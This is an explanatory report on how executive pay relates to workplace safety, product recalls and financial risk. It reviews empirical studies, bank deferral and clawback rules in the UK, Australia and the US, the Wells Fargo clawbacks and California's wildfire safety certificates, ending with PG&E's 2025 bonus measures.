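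Comparing each company with its own past avoids that mistake but can wrongly credit a new pay plan with a fall in injuries. Many companies change their pay plans because something has gone wrong. *Navigating ESG Storms* (Kuang, Qin and Wu, 2024) found that after influential media exposed companies' environmental, social or governance failures, the companies significantly reduced the earnings-based part of their chief executives' pay and replaced it with non-financial measures. Boeing did much the same in 2024. Such a company may also hire safety staff and face closer inspection, either of which could reduce injuries.

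Injuries would tend to fall even without those changes. Suppose 100 companies each average 20 serious injuries a year, with random variation from year to year. The ten with the most injuries one year, about 28 each, respond by adding a safety target. The next year they will average about 20 again, a fall of nearly 30%, even if the target has no effect.

Chief executives also differ in ways that have little to do with pay. Claims Journal (2026) describes research on more than 500 heads of large US companies that linked workplace injuries to natural disasters in the places where these executives grew up. If cautious executives both prefer safer forms of pay and run safer plants, a study that ignores temperament will overstate the pay plan's effect on safety.

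The more convincing studies therefore use an event that changed executives' incentives for reasons unrelated to a company's safety record, such as a new law or accounting rule. They compare the companies it affected with similar companies it did not affect. Such events are rare, and they tend to change other things besides pay.

### Whether environmental and social targets change results

*Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) reports the most favourable results. The researchers used the proxy statements of S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013 (4,533 yearly observations) to record whether executives' pay depended on any social or environmental goal. They measured how each company changed after adopting such a goal, allowing for its size, profits, debt and other features of its pay plan. In the year after adoption,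 a company's market value relative to its assets was 3.1% higher, its toxic emissions were 8.7% lower, and its score for social and environmental strengths was 5.2% higher.

The benefits depended on the type of goal. Goals for the environment or local communities were followed by lower emissions and more patents on green technology. Goals concerning employees or customers had no statistically significant effect on any outcome Flammer and colleagues measured. This result is discouraging for safety targets but far from decisive, because they had no data on injuries and their estimates for these goals were too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

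Because companies choose their own pay plans, Flammer and colleagues used two state laws to study the effect of pay goals. Texas in 2006 and Nebraska in 2007 allowed directors to consider the interests of employees, communities and others besides shareholders. Companies incorporated in those states then became about 14 percentage points more likely to adopt a social or environmental pay goal. Attributing a later fall in emissions at these companies to the pay goals assumes that the laws affected emissions only by changing pay. But directors who may consider communities' interests can also cut pollution without changing anyone's bonus. Flammer and colleagues conceded this problem for their social and environmental scores.

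This second method's estimates of the effects on company value and emissions are also surprisingly close to the first's. They are identical to three decimal places and only slightly less precise. One would expect them to be much less precise, because the new information comes only from companies incorporated in two states. The match therefore supports the first method's results less than it appears to.

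*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found weaker effects. It covered 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. Including some ESG measure in the pay plan made no significant difference to a company's direct carbon emissions, but emissions fell at companies that named carbon emissions as a measure. ESG ratings from two of the three rating firms improved, though raters often disagree about the same company. Cohen and colleagues described their results as "not statistically strong", and they had no outside event that would let them separate the effect of pay from the effect of a company's general decision to become greener.

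They also found no sign that companies became more profitable, and some sign of slightly lower share returns. This conflicts with the 3.1% gain in value that Flammer and colleagues found. The findings could both be correct, because the samples cover different periods and countries, and market prices can rise years before profits do. But boards have little firm evidence that a safety target will pay for itself.

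Both studies suggest that a target mostly affects the outcome it covers. *Implicit versus explicit contracting in executive compensation for environmental and social performance* (2024) adds that schemes in which the board judges performance without a stated formula have no effect on goals that are easy to measure. They do work for goals such as community engagement, sometimes better than explicit targets. For safety, this would favour a formula for overdue inspections and a broader judgement for matters such as whether staff feel free to report faults. However, executives who are paid by formula also know exactly which number to manipulate.

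### Whether the targets change pay

Two studies suggest that ESG targets have little effect on executives' pay, which limits the financial incentive to meet them. Badawi and Bartlett found that ESG targets in the annual bonus determined an average of 2.5% of a chief executive's total target pay, rising to 3.4% in energy and 3.7% at utilities. Cohen and colleagues found that at companies with ESG measures, a 1% cut in emissions was associated with an increase of about 0.05% in salary and cash bonus. That is $2,000 for a chief executive who receives $4 million in cash, about the median at big US companies.

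Under the multitasking model, companies should weaken their financial incentives when they add ESG targets, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation*, calculated that the expected sensitivity of pay to the usual financial measures falls by about 20%. Cohen and colleagues found that financial measures gained weight and that ESG measures mainly displaced other non-financial ones. Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober (2024), in *Beyond ESG*, found little effect on what executives actually received. They concluded that boards choose measures largely to win shareholders' support for the pay plan and the company's strategy.

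These studies measure different things. A bonus plan can reduce profit's weight on paper and still pay out almost as before, for example if the executive easily meets the new targets. The effect probably also varies by industry. According to *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), large companies, especially in finance, often list many discretionary ESG measures with no meaningful weight, while energy companies, utilities and manufacturers tend to use binding ones.

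### How rarely executives miss these targets

Badawi and Bartlett checked how executives had scored against each bonus target in the 2023 proxy season, wherever the company disclosed enough to tell.

| Result for the year | ESG targets (247 companies) | Financial targets (479 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded every target | 188 (76%) | 212 (44%) |
| Met some and missed others | 53 (21%) | 160 (33%) |
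| Missed every target | 6 (2%) | 107 (22%) |

This agrees with WTW's figures on payouts and contradicts those of the pay consultants Kay, Kesner and Oglesby.

The executives may have performed very well, or their boards may have set easy targets. Strong performance should have improved the companies' ESG ratings, but companies that met all their ESG targets did not improve their ratings more than companies that missed some. Shareholders were also more likely to vote against the pay plan at companies that met all their ESG targets, but not at companies that met all their financial targets. Badawi and Bartlett therefore favoured the explanation that some boards set easy targets. The evidence is suggestive at best, because ESG ratings are poor measures of performance, shareholders vote against pay plans for many reasons, and results from a single year may reflect unusual profits that year.

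Safety targets seem to be an exception. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, 30 missed a safety target, usually the recordable injury rate. EOG Resources, an oil and gas producer, met or exceeded its goals for methane, flaring, spills and gas capture but failed to bring its injury rate below its three-year average. Badawi and Bartlett suggested that injury targets are harder to soften because companies must calculate the rate in a standard way and report it to the regulator. A target for "progress on culture" is not subject to these requirements. In fiscal 2023, Microsoft's board scored Nadella at 110% on culture, diversity and sustainability, partly for carrying out layoffs with "dignity and respect".

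However, executives can miss an injury target through bad luck. A company that is exactly as safe as it was last year will miss a target set at last year's rate about half the time. Frequent misses are therefore good evidence that boards have not rigged the target, but they do not show that executives have to work hard to meet it. Safety may also account for many of the misses simply because many companies use it as a target.

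### Safety pay and recorded injuries

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at a meeting of management accountants, directly tests the link between safety-based pay and injuries. Companies had fewer injuries when executives' pay depended on safety, and when executives stood to gain or lose more as the share price moved. They had more injuries when executives' bonuses were more sensitive to performance, and when executives' shares and options gained more from a volatile share price. The conference summary gives the direction of each relationship but not its size.

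The researchers counted only recorded injuries, and safety pay can also lead companies to hide injuries. Better statistics cannot fix this weakness in the finding on safety pay. It matters less for the findings on shares and ordinary bonuses, which do not directly reward a low injury count.

After a major US corporate governance reform in 2002, many companies had to appoint more independent directors. The paper also reports that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and that boards with a new independent majority became less likely to include safety in executives' pay. Independent directors are supposed to keep executives from writing their own pay plans, but they may know less about the plant and care more about this year's earnings. If so, requiring compensation committees to be independent could protect shareholders' money without improving safety.

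A change in legal liability allows a cleaner comparison than the pay studies, none of which had an event that forced companies to add a safety target. In 2009, a ruling by Delaware's Supreme Court increased the legal liability of executives who do not sit on the board. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2021) compared workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere, and found that injury rates fell significantly at the Delaware companies. No company could choose when the court would rule, and a recession or a change in national safety rules would have affected both groups. The comparison suggests that executives can reduce recorded injuries when their personal incentives change. It does not show whether a bonus worth 2.5% of pay is enough to make them do it.

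### Stock options and recalls

Researchers agree more about which kinds of ordinary pay go with worse safety than about whether safety targets help. Stock options are the clearest case. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports that Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. They calculated the share of each executive's pay that came as options over two years, then checked whether the company recalled a product in the following year. NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* adds that they covered makers of food, drink and medical devices, and counted the two more serious classes of recall.

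Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to an article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If the increase is proportional, a company with a 20% chance of a recall would then have a 27% chance. The result fits the theory that options encourage executives to gamble.

But boards give options to executives when they want bold moves, and a company launching many new products will have more recalls under any pay plan. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure, because a careful company may withdraw a faulty product that a careless one would leave on the shelves. The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives and almost absent for founders, who may care about the company regardless of their options. This is some evidence that the options themselves matter, because if they only reflected the kind of business a company was in,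 it is less obvious why the link would nearly disappear for founders.

*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* goes further by using an outside event, a mid-2000s accounting rule that made US companies record stock options as an expense. Many of them cut back on options as a result. The study found more workplace violations, and more serious ones, at companies whose chief executive stood to gain more if the share price became more volatile. The sample contained 1,916 US companies between 2000 and 2018, according to the American Accounting Association's *Do CEO Stock Options Lead to More Workplace Violations?*. The violations included breaches of labour law as well as health and safety offences, and the record contains only those that an authority caught.

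Evidence from the same accounting rule suggests that options can make workplaces safer when ordinary employees hold them. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* found lower injury rates at companies that gave staff options, apparently because employees stayed longer and cooperated more. The study ruled out the possibility that employees with options were just less willing to report problems.

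The two findings are compatible, since a machine operator with a few options cannot make risky decisions for the whole company. But the rule made every option more expensive, so a company might have cut both the chief executive's options and the staff's. Cutting the chief executive's options should have reduced injuries, while cutting the staff's should have increased them. If companies made both cuts, each study probably underestimated the effect it measured.

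### Pressure to meet earnings forecasts

Stock analysts publish forecasts of each company's profits, and share prices often fall when a company misses them. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether workers get hurt when managers strain to meet these forecasts. They could not observe this directly, so they compared companies that met or just beat the forecast, which are more likely to have strained to get there, with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

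*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts than at other companies. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the negative consequences of managing to quarterly earnings* gives a range of 5% to 15%. At 12%, a company that would otherwise have 160 injuries would have about 19 more. The study used official US injury records from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 companies, according to an article reposted by Metroforensics (2017).

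Companies that beat their forecasts by a wide margin did not have high injury rates, so the result is unlikely to arise just because busy factories have both more injuries and better profits. Caskey and Ozel also found that the extra injuries went with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, as one would expect if managers were postponing costs. Their study does not measure pay, though, and executives have reason to reach the forecast both because of their bonuses and shares and because they fear losing their jobs.

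*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, invested more in safety, and were more likely to put safety clauses in the chief executive's contract. Analysts may improve safety most of the time by asking questions, but harm it in quarters when profits are about to fall slightly short of forecasts. A board could protect maintenance budgets from cuts late in the financial year, when executives are most tempted to reduce spending to earn an earnings bonus.

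### Debt-like pay and pressure from lenders

Most of the evidence supports the theory that debt-like pay, such as pensions, makes executives more careful. Sundaram and Yermack (2005), in *Pay Me Later*, found that chief executives with large debt-like holdings ran their companies more conservatively and reduced the risk of default. Workplaces also report fewer injuries when the chief executive holds more debt-like pay, especially if injury claims strongly affect the company's insurance premiums.

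Age could explain part of this. Sundaram and Yermack found that pay shifts from equity towards debt as chief executives get older. Gilroy quotes Adam Wowak as saying that chief executives typically become more cautious the longer they stay in the job. An experienced executive with a large pension might run a safe company because of the experience rather than the pension. A study can adjust for age and years in the job, but not easily for what an executive has learned from an earlier accident.

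Actual lenders seem to have the opposite effect on safety. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) compares companies just either side of the limits that banks write into loans. A bank might require, for instance, that a company's debts stay below four times its yearly earnings. A company at 4.1 times is otherwise much like one at 3.9, but its breach gives the lender power over it. The study found more injuries and illnesses where lenders had gained this power, particularly at companies that were short of cash or had less active unions.

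This is one of the strongest designs in the literature, because a small difference in a financial ratio should not otherwise change how often workers get hurt. The study shows that a debt-like claim does not automatically make its holder care about safety. When a company is close to failing, its lenders may prefer to save on maintenance and take the cash, and an executive whose pension is about to fall due might reason the same way. The study does not refute the theory of debt-like pay, however, because an executive whose pension starts in ten years needs the company to last, while a bank that fears for its money wants the company to cut costs now.

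### Hospitals

Hospitals should be a good place to study pay and safety, because deaths are frequent enough to compare and researchers can adjust for how ill the patients were. In 2014, Karen Joynt and colleagues compared the pay of about 1,900 chief executives at roughly 2,700 nonprofit US hospitals with the hospitals' results. The executives earned about $600,000 on average in 2009. Pay was about $136,000 higher at hospitals with advanced technology and about $52,000 higher at hospitals with more satisfied patients. Pay was not associated with death rates, readmission rates, or the benefits the hospital provided to its community.

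Hospital boards apparently did not pay chief executives more for lower patient mortality, even though they could see the figures. However, Joynt and colleagues studied total pay in a single year, not the terms of bonuses. A hospital could tie 20% of its chief executive's bonus to mortality and still pay the same total as its neighbours. The results therefore describe what boards rewarded at the time, but do not show whether a bonus for reducing deaths would work.

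The hospital results resemble those for companies in that patient satisfaction and new equipment, like a company's ESG rating, are easy for a board to notice. Detecting a slightly lower death rate takes careful statistics.

### Why these methods cannot reach catastrophes

All of these studies measure common outcomes, such as injuries, recalls, violations and carbon emissions. Even a large effect on rare disasters would be hard to detect. Suppose a well-designed pay plan halved a refinery's yearly chance of a major explosion from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 years of refinery operation under each kind of plan. The United States has roughly 130 refineries, so if half adopted the new plan and half kept the old one, the study would take about 72 years, assuming no refinery changed its plan or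 equipment in that time.

Researchers could study smaller events instead, but they would have to know which ones lead to disasters. Lost-time injuries are not among them. NACD, an association of US company directors, notes that the Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without one when it exploded. Leaks of flammable gas and failed safety valves are more promising, but companies do not report them publicly in a standard way, as they do injuries, so researchers have no database like those used in the injury studies.

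Disasters of a kind that has never happened are even harder to study. If 300 refineries each ran for a year without one, the true risk could still be as high as 1% per refinery per year, since at that level of risk there would be a 5% chance of seeing no disasters. Every pay plan in the sample would have the same record of zero disasters, however much it encouraged executives to take risks.

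## Bank rules on deferred pay and clawback

Banking crises, like refinery explosions, are too rare for statistics to show much about how pay affects them. After the crisis that began in 2007, regulators in several countries nevertheless made banks defer bonuses and keep the power to cancel or recover them. Most companies in other industries do this only if their boards choose to.

### Why regulators blamed bank pay

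Suppose a banker makes loans in 2005 that earn £10 million that year and lose £40 million in 2008. If the bank pays the banker 10% of each year's profit in cash, the banker receives £1 million for 2005 and repays none of it in 2008, when the bank bears the full loss.

Some executives made a lot of money at banks that collapsed. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that bank chief executives lost heavily in the crisis on the shares they had kept, so they probably did not expect their banks to collapse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that banks did no better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were closer to those of shareholders. This fits the argument that shareholders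 themselves gain from risks that fall partly on lenders and taxpayers.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, issued standards for pay at banks in September 2009. In them, the FSB described pay as "one factor among many" in the financial crisis (FSB 2009), but *Compensation Practices*, the FSB's web page on the standards, calls it a "key contributing factor".

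The FSB wanted banks to defer 40–60% of the bonus of anyone whose decisions could expose the bank to serious risk, and more than 60% for the most senior staff. The deferral should last at least three years, and more than half of a bonus should be in shares or similar instruments. If the bank or the banker's business line lost money during the deferral, the bank should cancel any deferred cash it had not yet paid. The FSB also opposed guaranteed bonuses after a banker's first year, and asked banks to stop staff from insuring themselves against losing deferred pay. It wanted the pay of risk and compliance staff set independently of the businesses they check. These standards were not law, so each country had to write its own rules.

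### One bonus under the UK rules

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) apply pay rules to "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risks. The current deferral rules come from the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025).

If a large bank awards a senior manager a £1 million bonus in early 2027 for work in 2026, it must defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, or £468,000 in total. It may pay that sum in equal parts over four years. Under the rules before October 2025, it would have had to defer 60% of the whole bonus for seven years and could not have started paying the deferred part until the third year.

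| Years after the award | Paid under the old rules | Paid under the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £400,000 | £532,000 |
| 1 | 0 | £117,000 |
| 2 | 0 | £117,000 |
| 3 | £120,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £120,000 | £117,000 |
| 5 | £120,000 | 0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | 0 |
| 7 | £120,000 | 0 |

At least half of the bonus, £500,000, must be in shares or similar instruments. The old rules required this for both the upfront and deferred parts, so the manager could receive at most £200,000 in cash at the start. The bank can now put most of the shares in the deferred part and pay up to £500,000 in cash immediately. The manager must keep any upfront shares for a year but may sell deferred shares as soon as the bank hands them over.

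A bank can cancel a deferred payment (malus) only until the money is paid. Clawback, which recovers money already paid, applies for at least seven years after the award, and for up to ten for a senior manager if an investigation is still running. Suppose that three and a half years after the award, the bank discovers that the manager hid losses in 2026. It can cancel the last £117,000, but has to recover the other £883,000 from the manager, who may have spent it. Under the old rules, it could have cancelled £480,000.

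### Why the UK loosened its rules

The UK regulators first removed a cap on bonuses, according to *PS21/25*, a law firm's summary of the later reforms (Shamsee, Loxley and colleagues, 2025). The cap, an EU rule, limited a bonus to the banker's fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval. The regulators abolished it in October 2023, arguing that it had led banks to raise salaries. A bank cannot claw back a salary and finds it hard to cut one in a bad year.

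In November 2024, the regulators proposed cutting the deferral period for senior managers' bonuses from seven years to five. After consulting the industry, they settled on four. They wanted simpler rules, closer to those of other countries, so that UK banks could compete for staff. Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, said the changes would "cut red tape without encouraging the reckless pay structures" behind the 2008 crisis, according to FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years*.

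In the PRA's internal analysis, 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half did so within three. This is a good argument against the three-year deferral that some respondents wanted. It supports four years less strongly, because 30% of cases would still be left to clawback or to cuts in the banker's later bonuses. That share is probably smaller in practice, since the deferral period starts at the award, which can be a year or more after the decision. But the bank pays the deferred money in stages, and has paid three-quarters of it by the third anniversary of the award. The analysis also leaves out any harm that nobody has discovered yet.

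The regulators expect banks to freeze payments to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a pay cut. After a bad outcome, banks must also consider cutting the pay of managers further up the chain. When setting bonuses, they must take account of how well senior managers deal with the PRA's supervisory priorities. This gives an outside body some influence over what the bonus rewards, much as inspectors' ratings do at some US nuclear plants.

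Banks may apply the shorter deferral to bonuses they have already awarded but not fully paid. A banker who took a risk in 2022 expecting to wait seven years for the full bonus may therefore get it early. Long deferral will do less to deter bankers from taking risks if they think that regulators and their employer may later agree to shorten it.

### Australia's rule on what bonuses reward

The UK rules mostly concern when a banker is paid, but Australia also regulates what the bonus rewards. Under the standard CPS 511, large banks, insurers and pension funds must give "material weight" to non-financial measures in every performance-related part of a person's variable pay. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) originally proposed that financial measures determine no more than half. Banking Day reports that APRA dropped this limit after strong opposition from the industry, which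 considered it too prescriptive.

APRA's *Prudential practice guide CPG 511 Remuneration* (2026) advises boards to treat the weight on a non-financial measure as material only if it is large enough to influence a person's decisions and good financial results cannot overshadow it. Microsoft's 10% weight for security would probably fail that test, because good financial results could make up for a zero on security. But the guidance is not binding and gives no minimum percentage. Its examples of non-financial measures range from audit findings and breaches to employee engagement and strategic goals, although APRA warns boards not to let the broader measures crowd out risk management.

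APRA also discourages some practices that appeared after the accidents and security failures described earlier. It says boards should not wait until a problem becomes public before cutting pay, and should not offset a cut with a higher salary, as Transocean in effect did for its chief executive after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Boards should get an assessment directly from senior risk staff instead of relying on executives' self-assessments. APRA suggests that boards record every decision, including decisions not to cut pay, so that they treat similar cases alike.

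Deferral is longer in Australia than in the UK. In an example from the Australian regulator, APRA, a chief executive with a A$1 million bonus receives 40% in the first year and 20% in each of the fourth, fifth and sixth. The Australian period starts at the beginning of the year for which the executive earns the bonus, while the UK period starts at the award, so six years in Australia correspond to about five in the UK.

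### The US rules that never arrived

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation, required six agencies to write joint rules on incentive pay at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The rules were to ban incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks and make firms disclose information about their incentive pay, according to the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016).

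The agencies proposed a rule in April 2011, which received more than 10,000 comments, and a different one in 2016, according to Davis Polk (2024). The 2016 version would have made senior executives at the largest institutions defer 60% of their annual incentive pay for four years, and allowed clawback for seven years. The agencies finalized neither rule. In May 2024, four of the six agencies proposed the 2016 text again, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them, and ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that the proposal could not advance without all six. Troutman (2024) quotes Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, as saying he would first "like to understand the problem we're solving".

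In March 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the four agencies, withdrew its staff's authority to publish the proposal (FDIC, 2025). The 2025 federal regulatory agenda then moved section 956 to the list of long-term projects, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025). The US still has no such rule, 16 years after Congress ordered one.

US banks have supervisory guidance on incentive pay. In February 2026, the regulator of national banks was renewing the guidance's paperwork requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *OCC Renews Guidance Collection on Fair Bank Incentive Compensation Policies* (2026). Supervisors have had some success without a formal rule. By 2011, senior executives at the large banks they reviewed had more than 60% of their incentive pay deferred on average, above the FSB's general range. But a bank can drop voluntary deferral more easily than deferral required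 by law.

### What Wells Fargo took back

No section 956 rule was in place when Wells Fargo made some of the largest pay recoveries in corporate history. Staff in its retail bank had opened accounts that customers had not authorised, and Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people for improper sales practices between 2011 and early 2016. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by Wells Fargo's independent directors gives the main amounts taken from John Stumpf, the chief executive, Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail bank, and other senior leaders.

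| Date | Executive | Amount | What the board took |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Stumpf | about $41 million | Unvested share awards, with his agreement |
| September 2016 | Tolstedt | $19 million | Unvested share awards |
| February 2017 | Eight other senior leaders | about $32 million | 2016 bonuses and up to half of a 2014 share award |
| April 2017 | Tolstedt | about $47 million | Share options, after a finding of cause for dismissal |
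| April 2017 | Stumpf | about $28 million | Pay he had received in March 2016 from a 2013 share award |

The board took back or cancelled more than $180 million in pay across all executives, according to Wells Fargo (2017). No US law allowed it to recover pay for sales abuses, so it relied on the bank's own arrangements with its executives. Of the $135 million or so that it took from Stumpf and Tolstedt, only Stumpf's $28 million had already been paid out. The rest was shares they had not yet received and options they had not yet exercised, which the board could cancel because the pay had been deferred.

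The board acted late. A newspaper described the abuses in 2013, and the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank in May 2015. Stumpf still received the $28 million ten months after that lawsuit. The board first acted on pay in September 2016, 17 days after the bank's settlements with regulators and the city made the dismissals public. Managers had also understated the dismissals to the board. In May 2015, they told its risk committee about 230, although a later count found 1,327 in 2014 alone.

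Wells Fargo staff who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses. Managers ranked branches every day and set goals that they expected only half of the regions to meet. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It rose above 95% by 2016, after the bank had eased its goals and increased its scrutiny. The bank concluded that it had to abolish sales goals as well as change its bonuses. Clawing back executives' pay would not by itself have relieved the pressure on branch staff.

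### Evidence on whether the rules work

The Bank of England tested bonus rules in a laboratory experiment, which Harris, Tanaka and colleagues reported in 2018. Participants chose between investments with different levels of risk. They took less risk when the experimenters capped their bonus or could reduce it after losses than when the bonus was simply a share of profits. But these effects weakened when participants had to reach a high target to get any bonus.

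A profit target can cancel the rule's effect, as an invented example shows. A safe investment earns £5 million, while a risky one is equally likely to earn £12 million or lose £8 million. In the last column, the bank pays a bonus only if profit reaches £10 million.

| Banker's average pay | 10% of any profit | 10% of profit, minus 10% of any loss | The same, with the £10 million target |
|---|---|---|---|
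| Safe investment | £500,000 | £500,000 | 0 |
| Risky investment | £600,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

Clawback makes a safe investment more attractive to a banker, unless the profit target is so high that the safe investment earns no bonus. A board that adds clawback to a bonus plan with very demanding profit targets may therefore achieve little. The experiment supports this reasoning, but its participants played for small sums over a short time rather than years, with no colleagues or careers to consider.

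Field evidence on the bonus cap supports the UK regulators' reason for abolishing it. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner found that EU banks raised executives' fixed pay to make up for the cap, and did not find that the banks took less risk. Deferral could have a similar effect, because bankers value money less if they have to wait for it and may lose it, so they may demand more pay or a higher salary. The PRA hopes that shorter deferral will encourage banks to shift pay back from salaries to bonuses, which are subject to malus and clawback.

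Most field studies of clawback concern US companies that adopted it voluntarily to deter false accounting. Chan, Chen and colleagues found in 2015 that such companies manipulated their accounts less but did more to raise short-term profits through business decisions such as cutting research spending. An oil company could do the equivalent by postponing maintenance. Companies that volunteer for clawback may differ from others in ways that affect these results.

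None of this shows whether the rules have made bank failures less likely. Governments also made banks hold much more capital after 2008, which would reduce failures however banks paid their staff. Deferral is not enough to prevent failure, since Credit Suisse had deferred much of its senior bankers' bonuses for years before it collapsed in 2023.

### Clawback outside banking

The SEC's Rule 10D-1, which Dodd-Frank also required, applies to nearly all companies listed in the US, whatever their industry. The SEC adopted it in 2022, and companies had to have a clawback policy by December 2023. If a company corrects a material error in its accounts, it must recover the excess incentive pay that its executives received over the previous three financial years. For example, if an executive received a $1.5 million bonus based on reported profit but would have received $1 million based on the corrected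 profit, the company must recover $500,000, even if the executive had nothing to do with the error.

The rule does not cover safety failures or shares that an executive earns just by staying in the job. To recover pay after an explosion or a security breach, a board needs a wider policy of its own, such as Boeing's.

In March 2023, the criminal division of the US Justice Department began a three-year pilot program that rewarded companies for recovering pay from wrongdoers. A company that settled a criminal case with the division had to include compliance with the law in its criteria for bonuses. If it also recovered pay from employees involved in the crime, or from supervisors who knew of it or ignored it, the department reduced its fine by the same amount. The company kept the recovered money, so clawing back $2 million left it $4 million better off, before legal costs. If the company tried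 in good faith to recover pay and failed, the department could reduce the fine by up to a quarter of the amount the company had sought.

The sums were small compared with the fines. Albemarle, a chemicals company that settled a bribery case in 2023, had its penalty reduced by about $763,000 for withholding bonuses and still paid about $98 million. The scheme's original term ended in March 2026. It could have covered some safety failures, since BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the Deepwater Horizon deaths. But it applied only where prosecutors could establish a crime, and most decisions to postpone a repair are not crimes, even if the repair turns out to have been urgent.

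## Utilities whose regulators approve or ban bonuses

Bank regulators mostly control when bankers receive bonuses, but two utility regulators have gone further. In California, an electricity company that wants full protection from the cost of wildfires must get the state to approve how it pays its executives. In England and Wales, the water regulator can ban performance pay at a company that causes serious pollution or fails other standards.

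### What approval is worth to a Californian utility

In November 2018, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company filed for bankruptcy two months later. In 2019, California passed Assembly Bill 1054, which created a fund to help utilities pay for the fires they cause. The law also offers each utility a yearly safety certificate. The consumer group TURN (2021) describes two financial benefits of holding a certificate.

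The first concerns who pays for a fire. A utility that wants its customers to bear the cost normally has to prove that it acted reasonably. If it has a certificate, regulators presume that it did unless someone shows otherwise. If regulators decide that a utility with a certificate was imprudent, the law limits what it must repay to the fund to 20% of the shareholders' investment in its power lines. Suppose that investment is $20 billion and an imprudent utility causes a fire that costs the fund $10 billion. The utility would repay at most $4 billion with a certificate, but could owe the full $10 billion without one.

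A company with billions at stake has a strong reason to satisfy the regulator about pay. But because the limit also protects shareholders from much of the cost of a fire, they have less reason to insist on safety themselves, and the pay rules have to make up for some of that.

### What the regulator checks

Two of the seven conditions for a certificate concern executive pay, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. Bonuses must promote safety and depend on metrics that are "measurable and enforceable". New contracts must tie most of an executive's pay to objective results, include no guaranteed bonuses, and hold back a significant part of the pay for at least three years. The harshest provision, which is optional, allows a pay plan to base all incentive pay on safety and cancel all of it if the utility causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone.

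The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, known as Energy Safety, reviews the plans. It requires utilities to list the executives covered, explain why other senior managers are excluded, and describe how each bonus measure promotes safety. It does not set or approve the amounts executives earn.

The regulator, Energy Safety, can approve very different plans. Its *Final Approval of SDGE's 2023 Executive Compensation Structure* accepted a plan from San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) that tied 53% of the annual bonus to safety but based long-term awards entirely on financial results. Long-term awards made up 48% of executives' target pay and the annual bonus only about 18%, so safety determined roughly a tenth of target pay. Energy Safety said SDG&E "may also want to consider" withholding pay after a catastrophic fire, but did not require it.

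### PG&E's bonus for 2025

PG&E's plan puts much more weight on safety. PG&E's *2026 Joint Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the results for 2025. Each measure could pay up to 200% of its target amount.

| Measure | Weight | Score, % of target | Contribution to payout, % of target bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires started by equipment in risky places and weather | 25% | 110 | 27.5 |
| Quality of inspections to prevent fires | 10% | 198 | 19.8 |
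| Gas pipes damaged by digging | 5% | 200 | 10.0 |
| Safety and reliability of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant | 5% | 200 | 10.0 |
| Working condition of dam outlets | 5% | 200 | 10.0 |
| Serious injuries | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Customers with repeated power cuts | 5% | 200 | 10.0 |
| Customer satisfaction | 5% | 75 | 3.8 |
| Core earnings per share | 20% | 200 | 40.0 |
| Operating cash flow | 10% | 79 | 7.9 |
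| Total | 100% | | 139.0 |

Chief executive Patricia Poppe had a target bonus of $2.1 million and received $2.9 million. Her long-term award had a target value of $11.9 million, of which about $3.3 million depended on strengthening power lines and completing repairs in areas at high risk of fire. Counting the bonus and the long-term award, about 30% of her target pay depended on safety, compared with roughly 1% that depended on security at Microsoft.

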